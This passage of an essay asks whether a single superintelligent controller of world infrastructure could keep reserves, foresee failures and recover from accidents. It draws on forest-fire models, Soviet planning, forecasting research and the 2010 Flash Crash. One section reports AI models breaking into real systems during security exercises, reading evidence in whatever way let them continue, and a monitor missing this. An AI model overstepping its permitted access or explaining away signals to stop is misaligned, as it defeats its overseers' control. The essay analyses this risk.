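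Separate owners also had a disadvantage. As their number grew, the largest fires got larger, provided lightning struck where the owners expected. Adding owners therefore improved protection against a change in where lightning struck, but weakened it against rare large fires under the expected pattern.

### A planner that fears large losses

Trying to get the highest average result can be dangerous even when the forecasts are right. Suppose a gambler has a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake on each bet and a 40 percent chance of losing it. Betting everything each time gives the highest average return, and after 20 bets gamblers would have an average of about 38 times their starting sum. But that average is high because about 1 gambler in 27,000 would be extremely rich, while the rest would have nothing left.

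*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) describes a planner who divides a forest into patches to maximise the average number of surviving trees. In this forest, fires of at least four times a given size are only about eight times less likely than fires of at least that size, so very large fires are far more common than most people would expect. The best patch area also changes quite slowly with risk. Where sparks are eight times as likely, patches are a quarter of the size. A single controller that maximised the world's average output might accept similar risks for the whole world.

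Newman and colleagues then gave the planner a strong dislike of large losses. They measured how good an outcome is by

u = (1 − s)^α / α,

where s is the share of the forest that burns. If α is 1, the planner cares only about the average. Lower values make large losses count for more. When α is −1, for example, losing 90 percent of the forest is nine times as bad as losing half, and losing 99 percent is 99 times as bad. Losing everything is infinitely bad, so the planner avoids any design in which it could happen.

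They tested stronger versions of this on a grid of 128 by 128 plots. A planner that maximized only average yield kept 90.4 percent of the maximum possible yield. A cautious planner with α at −3 kept 90.0 percent, and a more cautious one with α at −5 kept 88.8 percent. Both cautious planners eliminated fires that destroyed the whole forest, and even the more cautious one lost less than 2 percent of the yield by doing so.

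This is the best evidence that a controller could keep slack. A company that charged 2 percent more than riskier rivals might lose its customers, but a controller with no rivals could bear that cost indefinitely. It would do so only if its goals made it averse to large losses. Greater intelligence would help it find the cautious design but wouldn't give it a reason to prefer that design.

Barriers might also require more resources outside the model, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge. A firebreak in their forest takes the place of a few trees, whereas a second world supply of computer chips would require more factories, skilled workers and specialised machines.

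Newman and colleagues also suggest that the cautious forest should cope better with unexpected sparks or a gap in a firebreak, because its largest patches are smaller. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The formula protects against losses the planner already thinks possible, so a planner that wrongly ruled out a type of disaster would have no reason to prepare for it, however cautious it was.

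### Soviet taut planning

The Soviet Union is the closest historical example of a large industrial economy under one planner. For about sixty years, central planners decided most of what its factories made and which supplies they received. They set targets close to, or even above, what a factory could produce with its supplies, and left little in reserve. Economists call this taut planning. The planners hoped it would force managers to find unused capacity.

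Soviet factory managers responded by hiding their slack. If a factory exceeded its target, the planners often raised the target the next year, so managers had reason to make their factories look less productive than they were. For his 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, the economist Joseph Berliner interviewed people who had left the Soviet Union. They described asking for more materials than they needed and keeping secret stocks as a "safety factor". Factories also employed fixers who travelled to find missing supplies.

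Taut planning therefore removed less slack than the planners intended, because it moved slack from the official plan into hidden stocks. Nobody could see how much these stocks held or send them where they were most needed. A factory might have a warehouse full of steel while another nearby stood idle for lack of it.

This history counts against the idea that a single planner will naturally keep reserves because it has no competitors inside its territory. But the Soviet Union had rivals outside its territory, which a singleton would not. It was trying to catch up with richer countries and match the United States in weapons, so it was under the kind of pressure that Woods describes. It also kept large state reserves for wartime. Its planners understood the value of slack but gave more weight to war than to ordinary shortages of parts or consumer goods.

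Taut planning caused chronic shortages but no sudden collapse. Output fell most when central planning ended, and the economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer offered an explanation in their 1997 article *Disorganization*. Under the plan, many firms had relied on a single supplier for a vital input. Once planners stopped giving orders, suppliers could sell to someone else or demand better terms. Negotiations sometimes failed, and one missing input could stop a whole chain of production.

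The risk that a missing input stops production grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a product needs 20 inputs, each from a single supplier, and each supplier has a 5 percent chance of dropping out, the chance of getting all 20 is 36 percent. With two independent suppliers for each input, it is 95 percent. Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell furthest for the goods with the most complex production, and that disorganisation mattered more in the former Soviet Union than in Central Europe. Elliott and colleagues cite this as evidence of a large shock to supply relationships. Other changes happened at the same time, including the break-up of the Soviet Union and sharp cuts in military spending, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to disorganisation.

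The collapse does show that the planner itself may fail, a danger that models of a single planner leave out. While the plan was in force, a second supplier for each input could look wasteful, since the planners could order the first one to deliver. When their authority disappeared, all the relationships that depended on it weakened together. An integrated controller would make deliveries even more reliable, so it would have less everyday need for second suppliers, and the world would be less prepared for losing it. It would keep those suppliers only if it counted its own failure among the risks to insure against.

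### Goals, knowledge and power

The Soviet planners had the wrong priorities, poor information and a great deal of power, and these had different effects on slack.

The planners' goals explain why they set taut targets. They wanted rapid growth, especially in heavy industry and weapons, and accepted shortages elsewhere. With the same information and powers, planners who had the cautious goals that Newman and colleagues describe could have set lower targets and kept more civilian stocks. The fault here was in the planners' goals, and a more capable controller with the same goals would probably have pursued them more thoroughly.

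Because central planners did not know what each factory could really produce, they wasted resources and often set impossible targets. But they also could not find all the hidden stocks, some of which kept factories running when deliveries failed. A controller with sensors in every warehouse would find these stocks easily. It could then share them out properly, which would be a great improvement if it kept the total large enough, but it could also use them up to raise output.

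A controller can also determine how much slack exists more easily than how much is needed. Sensors can measure the stock in a warehouse today, but a controller can estimate the chance of a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster only from indirect evidence. It might become very good at finding unused reserves before it was good at judging which were safe to remove. In the grain example at the start, a controller that put the yearly chance of famine at 1 in 10,000 would sell the grain. If the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the grain was worth twice what it cost to store, and the controller might not discover its mistake for centuries.

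A single controller could require firebreaks that separate owners would never leave, or pay for extra suppliers that firms would do without. But the same power would let it overrule anyone who thought its reserves were too small. Today, a cautious town can store more food than its government recommends, and a company can keep spare parts that its competitors consider unnecessary. Many of these precautions are wasteful, but because people disagree about the dangers, some will be useful in a disaster that most people did not expect.

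A controller could preserve part of this protection by letting regions and households hold reserves that it could not use without their consent. It would lose some efficiency, and in an emergency it might be unable to move food from a region that had plenty to one that was starving. A fixed minimum reserve has a similar drawback, because a rule strict enough to keep the reserve from gradually shrinking might also delay the release of supplies when people needed them. A controller could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on the conditions for release, but an unforeseen disaster might not meet them.

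## Whether superhuman foresight could find the dangerous interactions

A controller that could predict dangerous interactions would need fewer reserves and would know where to put them. Since an interaction is complex only if the operator cannot understand it, good enough foresight might remove Perrow's problem. But there may be too many combinations of failures to check, and small measurement errors may grow until a forecast is useless. The controller's model of the world may also leave out something important, and its own actions may change whatever it is trying to predict.

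### The number of combinations

A plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion sets of four parts. A controller that checked a million sets a second would finish these in half a day, but would need 43 years to check the sets of six. If the plant had a million parts, checking even the sets of four would take more than a billion years. Whether a controller could find the dangerous interactions by checking every set therefore depends largely on how many things usually have to go wrong together.

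Software failures seem to require only a few conditions to combine. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, looked at failures in several fields and found that combinations of relatively few conditions had caused them. NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* that later work covered thousands of failures, and that all or nearly all involved at most six variables. Three Mile Island, with its four failures, and Microsoft's outage of November 2026, with a hidden defect and three ordinary conditions, would both fall within that limit.

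One test can also cover many combinations. Suppose a program has 1,000 on-or-off settings. Each test sets all of them, so it covers one arrangement of every pair. Fourteen well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four arrangements of every pair, and 24 are enough for a million settings. As Kuhn and Reilly (2002) point out, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

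| Size of set | Sets among 1,000 settings | Time to check them one by one, at a million a second | Tests that are enough to try every set in every on/off arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | half a second | 14 |
| 3 | 166 million | 3 minutes | 160 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 11.5 hours | 430 |
| 6 | 1.4 quadrillion | 43 years | 2,500 |

This works for settings because a program can usually run with any mixture of them. Failures can't be combined as freely. If a test shuts half the valves in a chemical plant, the plant stops, and nobody learns what would have happened if only four had stuck. If a useful test can include no more than ten failures, it covers at most 210 sets of four, and covering all 41 billion sets takes at least 197 million tests. A controller would have to run nearly all of these tests in simulation, which would include only the interactions that somebody had put into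 the simulator.

Kuhn and colleagues also restrict their claim to variables with few possible values and to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events. The AWS outage of October 2025 depended on a sequence of events in which one program stalled between checking its plan and applying it. Ten events can happen in 3.6 million different orders, not counting differences in the time between them.

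The failure reports may also understate how many conditions dangerous combinations involve, because engineers can only report failures that have happened and that they managed to diagnose. A failure that needs ten rare conditions may not have happened yet.

AI systems are already good at searching large programs for mistakes. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. But people have repaired the flaws much more slowly than the AI found them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. VulnCheck thinks the tools are very useful for finding flaws,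 though it found discrepancies in the published data. Some large companies have sped up their repairs. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

A controller that ran all the world's software could make repairs without waiting for volunteers to read its reports. But it would still have to decide which of many thousands to make first, and each repair might itself interact with something else.

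### Problems that are hard in theory

Checking sets one at a time is crude, and better methods exist. An engineer can often turn a question such as "is there any combination of valve positions that would drain the core?" into a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a long list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy every condition or show that no such values exist.

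Nobody knows a method that is fast for every such puzzle. Many computer scientists used to believe that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, a belief called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. It is still unknown whether some method could solve every such puzzle in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size, a question called P versus NP.

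The refutation does not make large puzzles easy. If a puzzle with n variables took 2^√n steps, for example, the number of steps would grow more slowly than any exponential, but a puzzle with 10,000 variables would still take about 10³⁰ steps.

Results like these may not matter much in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, replies to the argument that hard problems will keep AI from achieving much more than humans. Gwern points out that the theory mostly describes the worst case and requires a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in the same sense as 3-SAT, yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest. Gwern adds that such arguments are weak where they rely on unproved conjectures, such as the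 Exponential Time Hypothesis, which may turn out to be false.

The average case is probably the relevant one for accidents, because a fault such as a corroded pipe isn't chosen to be hard for a program, as an attacker's input may be. But approximate answers are less helpful here than they are for routes. A route that is 0.05 percent too long is nearly as good as the best one. If one in a million of the 41 billion sets of four were dangerous, a search that missed 0.05 percent of the dangerous sets would leave about 20 in place.

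The benefit of more computing power depends on how quickly the work grows as parts are added. If the work grows with the fourth power of the number of parts, a controller with a million times as much computing power can handle a plant with about 32 times as many parts. If the work doubles with every extra part, the same controller can handle only about 20 more parts.

Gwern's most useful suggestion is to change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to predict stable processes and added, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A controller that could not check a plant might be able to replace it with one it could check. This is the chemical engineer's advice to modify the plant, and following it takes intelligence and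 also a willingness to accept a less efficient design.

### Small errors that grow

A controller could know every interaction in a system and still fail to predict what the system will do, because it never knows the present state exactly. In some systems a small error keeps doubling. If d is the doubling time, e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts for a time

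T = d × log₂(E / e).

If errors double every two days, ten more days of useful forecast need a starting error 32 times smaller.

| Extra length of forecast | Improvement needed if errors double every day | Every two days | Every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1,024 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 30 days | 1 billion times | 32,768 times | 64 times |

The weather may be even harder to predict than this. Small eddies change faster than large storms, so errors in them double faster and then spread to the larger movements of the air. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the second adds one day, the third half a day, and so on. Better instruments could then never add more than four days in total. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and have long believed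 that it limits forecasts of the weather on a particular day to about two weeks ahead.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit with GraphCast, an AI model trained on past weather. They made a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere at a moment in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly made slight adjustments to the starting state to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. For 61 of those times, they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, and it stayed useful for 27.5 days.

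The method required knowing the weather being forecast in advance. A real forecaster does not know it, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find these starting states in real time. They showed only that such states exist. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, so the better states were at least plausible.

Some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. If a model always makes storms too weak, starting it with storms that are too strong will improve its forecast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by an average of 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast.

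In a second paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts about as much as correcting the starting state had, and so did many mixtures of the two corrections, so they could not tell from GraphCast alone whether its errors came from the starting state or from the model. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this restriction, the gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64 percent to 10 percent.

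A controller whose forecast had failed would often not know whether a sensor or its own understanding was at fault. A second model with different weaknesses would help it find out, as long as the controller did not correct that model every time the two disagreed.

Researchers still disagree about whether the two-week limit is real. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast movements. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, made about a seventh of the error of a network trained on all the variables at every step. But only the second network reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors seen in the equations. Pangu-Weather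 shows a similar pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time does so for only two.

The butterfly effect is missing from AI models, which is a reason for caution about what they imply about the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim interpret its absence differently. Because their forecasts matched real weather, they think that small, fast errors may have little influence on large weather systems. But they used that same weather to produce the forecasts, which makes the match weaker evidence.

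Many accidents depend on details much smaller than a weather system. A good forecast of average damage to tankers would not have shown exactly where the wreck in the Mississippi cut the hull. But a controller only needs to forecast far enough ahead for its remedy to take effect. In Spain, a few minutes' warning might have been enough to connect more of the equipment that absorbs reactive power. Engineers also design most machines so that small errors die out, which is how a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting the weather.

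### How well AI forecasts events

Power stations and ports also depend on elections, strikes, prices and wars, for which there are no equations like those for the atmosphere. Forecasting contests give some idea of how well AI predicts such events.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten, so agreement among many forecasters did not guarantee accuracy.

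The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar result with another set of questions. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI models with forecasts from July 2024, by people who mostly worked alone and rarely updated them. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its warning is fair. The Metaculus contest does not have this problem, because people and bots answered at the same time.

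AI has therefore roughly caught up with very good human forecasters on questions of this kind, and a superintelligent system would presumably do better. But the skill these contests measure is only partly relevant to predicting accidents. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The answer is known within months, and forecasters know in advance roughly what kind of outcome to expect.

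Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to score. If one forecaster puts the chance of an event at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, a contest with a hundred such questions will almost certainly not show who is right. To be 95 percent sure that a type of plant has an accident less than once in 10,000 years of operation, someone would have to observe about 30,000 plant-years without one. A controller could instead estimate the risk by studying the plant's parts, but the estimate would depend on whether the controller had included the right ones.

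Forecasting also requires someone to write the questions. No one at AWS was estimating the chance that a clean-up program would delete the plan in use. A controller could write billions of questions for itself, a real advantage over any human institution, but those questions would still be based on its own understanding of what the world contains.

### What the model leaves out

Mathematical proof looks like the best way to handle the number of combinations, because one proof can cover all of them. If an engineer proves that a program never opens two valves together, that holds for every sequence of inputs, including those nobody thought of.

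AI has made it practical to write large proofs that used to be too laborious. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. The labour of writing proofs may soon no longer be the main obstacle to using them in engineering.

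Proofs might have prevented two of the cloud failures of 2025. Google's Service Control crashed when it read a blank field. Anyone trying to prove that no input could crash it would have found the flaw. At AWS, an attempt to prove that the clean-up never deletes the plan in use would have exposed the conflict between the two Enactors. Both requirements are short, and an engineer might well have thought of them beforehand.

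The London data centre is a harder case. Even a correct proof that its controller would start the generators whenever neither sensor detected voltage would not have prevented the outage. One sensor was on the wrong side of an open breaker, so it still detected voltage after the building had lost power. A proof about the program would not have covered where the sensors were placed.

A proof covers only what its specification mentions. The engineers could have added the breaker and the sensor's position to the specification, but it would then have relied on a drawing of the building, which the electrician might not have followed. Each addition removes one gap but relies on another description that may be wrong.

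A correct proof in pure mathematics can similarly fail to describe the physical world. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Real water will never move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. The proof is right about the equations, but an engineer also has to know where they stop describing water.

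Data can mislead a model in the same way. An essay on AI as a "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A more capable system would probably have noticed this mistake, since it was visible in the list of inputs. It is harder to notice a factor that no list includes, such as the salt water that weakened the Aloha fuselage in what Downer calls an epistemic accident.

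A system may also be wrong about where it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left a connection open. Anthropic had reported in July that neither it nor its partner in the exercises knew about the error. Nobody had designed this connection, just as nobody had designed the gap between the tanker's pump room and its engine room.

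The models had plenty of evidence that they had reached the real internet. One tested this at length and concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, but it eventually realised its mistake and stopped. Anthropic does not regard such errors as innocent, because the models tended to read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on with the task. In the most serious incident, making the evidence clearer had little effect on the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

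This weakens the idea that a capable system will correct a false picture once it has the facts. A controller with targets to meet might also find reasons to dismiss a reading that would oblige it to stop. Checking its reasoning might not be enough. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the most serious incident, the monitor read the model's reasoning, treated the setting as a simulation, and missed the danger. Separate copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw single pieces of evidence without the earlier part of the task. A controller could therefore show raw readings to copies of itself that had not been given its plans.

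Anthropic's tests before release had not prepared it for these incidents, because no security exercise had both given mixed signals about whether the setting was real and lacked a solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain. The models in these incidents were well short of superintelligent, and newer ones took harmful actions less often in a simulation of the incidents, though still in about 30 percent of runs. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but nobody could have deduced from the instructions that the connection was open, because that was a fact about a particular set of machines.

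### Predicting a world that the controller changes

Unlike weather forecasts, a controller's forecasts would often change the outcomes they predicted, because the controller would act on them. If it predicted a grain shortage in Lagos and shipped grain there, the shortage would not happen.

A forecast can still be correct when people react to it. Suppose the controller announces that x percent of drivers will take a certain bridge, and some drivers then avoid it, so that the true figure is 80 − 0.5x. An announcement of 80 percent would be wrong, since only 40 percent would come. But an announcement of about 53.3 percent would be right, because 80 − 0.5 × 53.3 is about 53.3. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct as long as people's reactions change smoothly with it. If people react in jumps, there may be no correct announcement.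 For instance, if everyone avoids the bridge when the forecast is above 50 percent and everyone takes it otherwise, every forecast will be wrong.

Even forecasts that the controller keeps secret can affect its own decisions, and to predict the world in a month, it has to predict the decisions it will make during that month. It cannot do this by simulating all its future reasoning in full, since that would take at least as long as the reasoning itself. It could use a simplified model of itself, but that model might be wrong in the unusual situations where accidents happen.

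Simple commitments would help. If the controller had bound itself never to close more than two ports at once, it could rely on that rule in the rest of its planning without predicting each decision. Predictability would be another kind of slack, and it would reduce performance somewhat every year because the rule would occasionally prevent the controller from taking the best action.

In one way, a single controller would have an easier task than any government has now. The world is hard to predict today in large part because states and companies hide their plans from one another and try to outguess each other's forecasts. A single controller would know its own plans for the power grid and the ports. It would still have to predict people and the physical world, but not a rival of equal intelligence.

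The controller's own growth works against this advantage. As it became more capable, it would probably run more machinery, including parts of itself. Suppose it became ten times as fast at checking combinations while the number of parts in the world also rose tenfold. The number of sets of four parts would rise about ten thousandfold, so the share it could check would fall by a factor of a thousand. Dividing the world into modules would avoid most of this, because ten times as many modules of the same size have only ten times as many sets inside them. To keep the world predictable, the controller would therefore have to limit the links it added as it grew, even when each new link looked useful.

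Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to tell whether the forecast was right. If the controller predicts that a transformer will fail and replaces it, the transformer does not fail, and the record looks the same as it would if the warning had been false. Engineers can inspect the old transformer for damage, but there may be nothing to inspect when the warning was about an interaction between a port, a price and a storm. The controller could ignore a random sample of its warnings to see how many come true. That would be acceptable for warnings of minor faults, but not for warnings of disasters, which most need checking.

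## Whether it could react and learn in time after a surprise

If the controller failed to foresee an accident, it could still try to limit the damage, recover, and learn enough to prevent the next one. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this strategy resilience. He thought it was usually better than anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", a phrase that could also describe the integrated controller.

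The DuPont company's nineteenth-century gunpowder works on the Brandywine river in Delaware are a good example of resilience. According to Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, explosions there were frequent, so the builders made the walls facing the river flimsy, which let blasts go out over the water and spared the neighbouring sheds. The builders had to expect explosions, but they did not need to know what would cause them.

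Wildavsky also thought that avoiding every risk was itself dangerous, because people become safer by trying new things and correcting their mistakes. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued in a letter headed *Trial Without Error* (1979) that the accident did not refute this view, since mistakes are a part of life.

But Wildavsky made an exception for a society in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Such a society, he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Resilience is therefore an option only if errors stay small long enough for someone to deal with them. A tightly coupled world might have to rely on foresight even if its foresight was poor.

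### Coupling relative to reaction time

How long is long enough depends on who is responding. A disturbance can be contained if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time for the damage to spread.

Tight coupling makes the right-hand side small, and a faster controller makes the left-hand side smaller. The same system can therefore be tightly coupled for a human crew and loosely coupled for a machine. Three of the recent infrastructure failures show how much faster the response would have needed to be:

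| Failure | Time before the damage spread | Time until people fixed the first fault | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 2.5 hours, as the leases on servers ran out | About 2.6 hours | 2 times, to save about half the leases |
| London data centre, October 2026 | 7 minutes, until the batteries were empty | About an hour | 9 times |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A few seconds | 40 minutes | Hundreds of times |

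A superintelligent system might well manage the first two, and perhaps the third, because the repair at Google consisted entirely of changes to software.

Thinking faster helps only with the part of the response that consists of thinking. If diagnosis takes a time D and physical action takes a time A, a controller that thinks s times as fast shortens the whole response by a factor of

(D + A) / (D/s + A).

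Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes to work out which valve has failed, and a backup valve then takes 2 minutes to close. A controller that thinks a thousand times as fast needs about 1 second for the diagnosis, so the total falls from 22 minutes to just over 2, which is about 11 times faster. Thinking even faster could save at most another second or so, and any larger gain would require a faster valve.

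Diagnosis may also have to wait for information. Perrow describes a trained fire crew that boarded the burning tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, opened a door and met a series of explosions. They believed the oil was giving off explosive gas, so they closed the door and stopped fighting the fire in that part of the ship. The explosions actually came from three small, nearly empty gas tanks stored just inside the door. A faster thinker in the same corridor would have had the same evidence, though it might have considered more explanations.

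Distance also limits how fast the system could react. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the other side of the world, and a reply takes as long again. Links through space could cut these times by a third at most. The devices that protect high-voltage lines from short circuits act within hundredths of a second. A controller that had to receive a reading and answer it within 0.02 seconds could be no more than 2,000 kilometres away, even with a perfectly straight cable and no computing time.

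Some control must therefore be local, however capable the centre is. The fastest devices must act before instructions from the centre could arrive, so they follow rules set in advance, which are a form of anticipation and can be wrong. In the Iberian blackout, many generators disconnected to avoid damage and made the disturbance worse, while the lines at the French border disconnected and kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe. A central controller could revise such rules every day, but it would be too slow to intervene during the event.

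Speed doesn't help a controller deal with its own internal faults, because they unfold just as fast. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as people do, a faulty line of reasoning can also produce orders a thousand times as fast. The extra speed doesn't change how tightly its internal parts are coupled relative to one another, but it makes the coupling much tighter for anyone supervising it. A person who takes five minutes to notice that something is wrong would be looking at the results of about three and a half days of mistaken work at human speed.

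### The Flash Crash of 2010

This has already happened in American financial markets, where programs trade with one another much faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate the share and futures markets.

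At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, but this one took about twenty minutes.

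The program used high trading volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers were rapidly reselling the contracts to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This was dangerous because the program's own sales could make it sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands m times in the next minute, the program would increase total trading, and so its own rate of selling, by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.09m). At m = 5, the factor is 1.8. If m is above about 11, the selling speeds up without limit until the program has nothing left to sell.

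Real buyers could not keep up with the selling. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech about the investigation, SEC official Berman (2010) describes how the orders waiting to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The price fell by 5 percent in about five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts among them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They also found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Their usual strategies no longer helped in those conditions.

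At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds because the next trades would have pushed the price outside a fixed range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through. The exchange then held an auction to set a new price, as it does at the start of each day. The price steadied and began to rise.

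CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery by letting buyers return. The company has an interest in saying so, and one event cannot prove it. But the selling program sold about half its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. This supports the company's explanation, because the recovery must have come mainly from buyers if the selling continued.

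Like DuPont's flimsy walls, the pause was a precaution that worked whatever the cause, so nobody had to understand the crash first. Five seconds is far too short for a person to diagnose anything, and the traders the SEC interviewed said they had not known what was going on. The pause also caused little disruption because a sale can wait five seconds, whereas a chemical reaction or a power grid often can't.

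The pause applied only to E-minis, and the worst prices came afterwards in the shares of individual companies. Many traders in those shares had set automatic limits and withdrew when the limits were reached. They could not tell whether the prices they saw were real or a fault in the data, and stopping was sensible in either case. Once enough of them had stopped, hardly any buyers were left. Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, was down 23 percent one minute and 36 percent the next, then rose by more than 25 percent in five minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier levels.

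Berman compares these uncoordinated pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, though everyone could see the field if they all stood or all sat. The SEC's remedy was to halt trading in a share on every exchange simultaneously if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

This counts in favour of a single controller, which could stop every market, port or factory at the same time. It would also find it easier to work out what had happened. E-minis trade on one exchange, and the regulators collected the data in a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges with different data formats, and a dedicated team needed three months to combine their records of one afternoon.

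The five-second trading pause in Chicago helped because there were buyers outside the falling market who had their own money and their own opinion of what the contracts were worth. If one system had been making every decision, the pause would only have given it five seconds to reconsider. That might be enough to correct a hasty mistake, but if the system had fundamentally misunderstood the situation, it would probably continue as before.

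### How aviation learns

Containing one accident is worth more if it makes the next less likely. Commercial aviation has the best record of this. In 2025 there were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements*, an IATA statement of October 2026, reports that fatal accidents fell over a decade from one in 3.5 million flights to one in 5.6 million, although the 2025 rate was worse, at one in 4.8 million.

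Pilots and controllers contributed to this record by reporting near-accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had already warned its pilots about the same hazard through its own incident reporting system. TWA had no such system, and the warning did not reach its crews.

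The US aviation regulator tried to set up a national reporting scheme in the late 1960s. It promised not to punish anyone, but pilots and controllers did not trust it enough to take part. After the Virginia crash, the regulator let the space agency NASA supervise a new scheme, and NASA hired an outside contractor to run it. People who reported a mistake received immunity except in extreme cases. Perrow writes that the new scheme soon received more than 4,000 reports a year, far more cases than the few crashes could provide.

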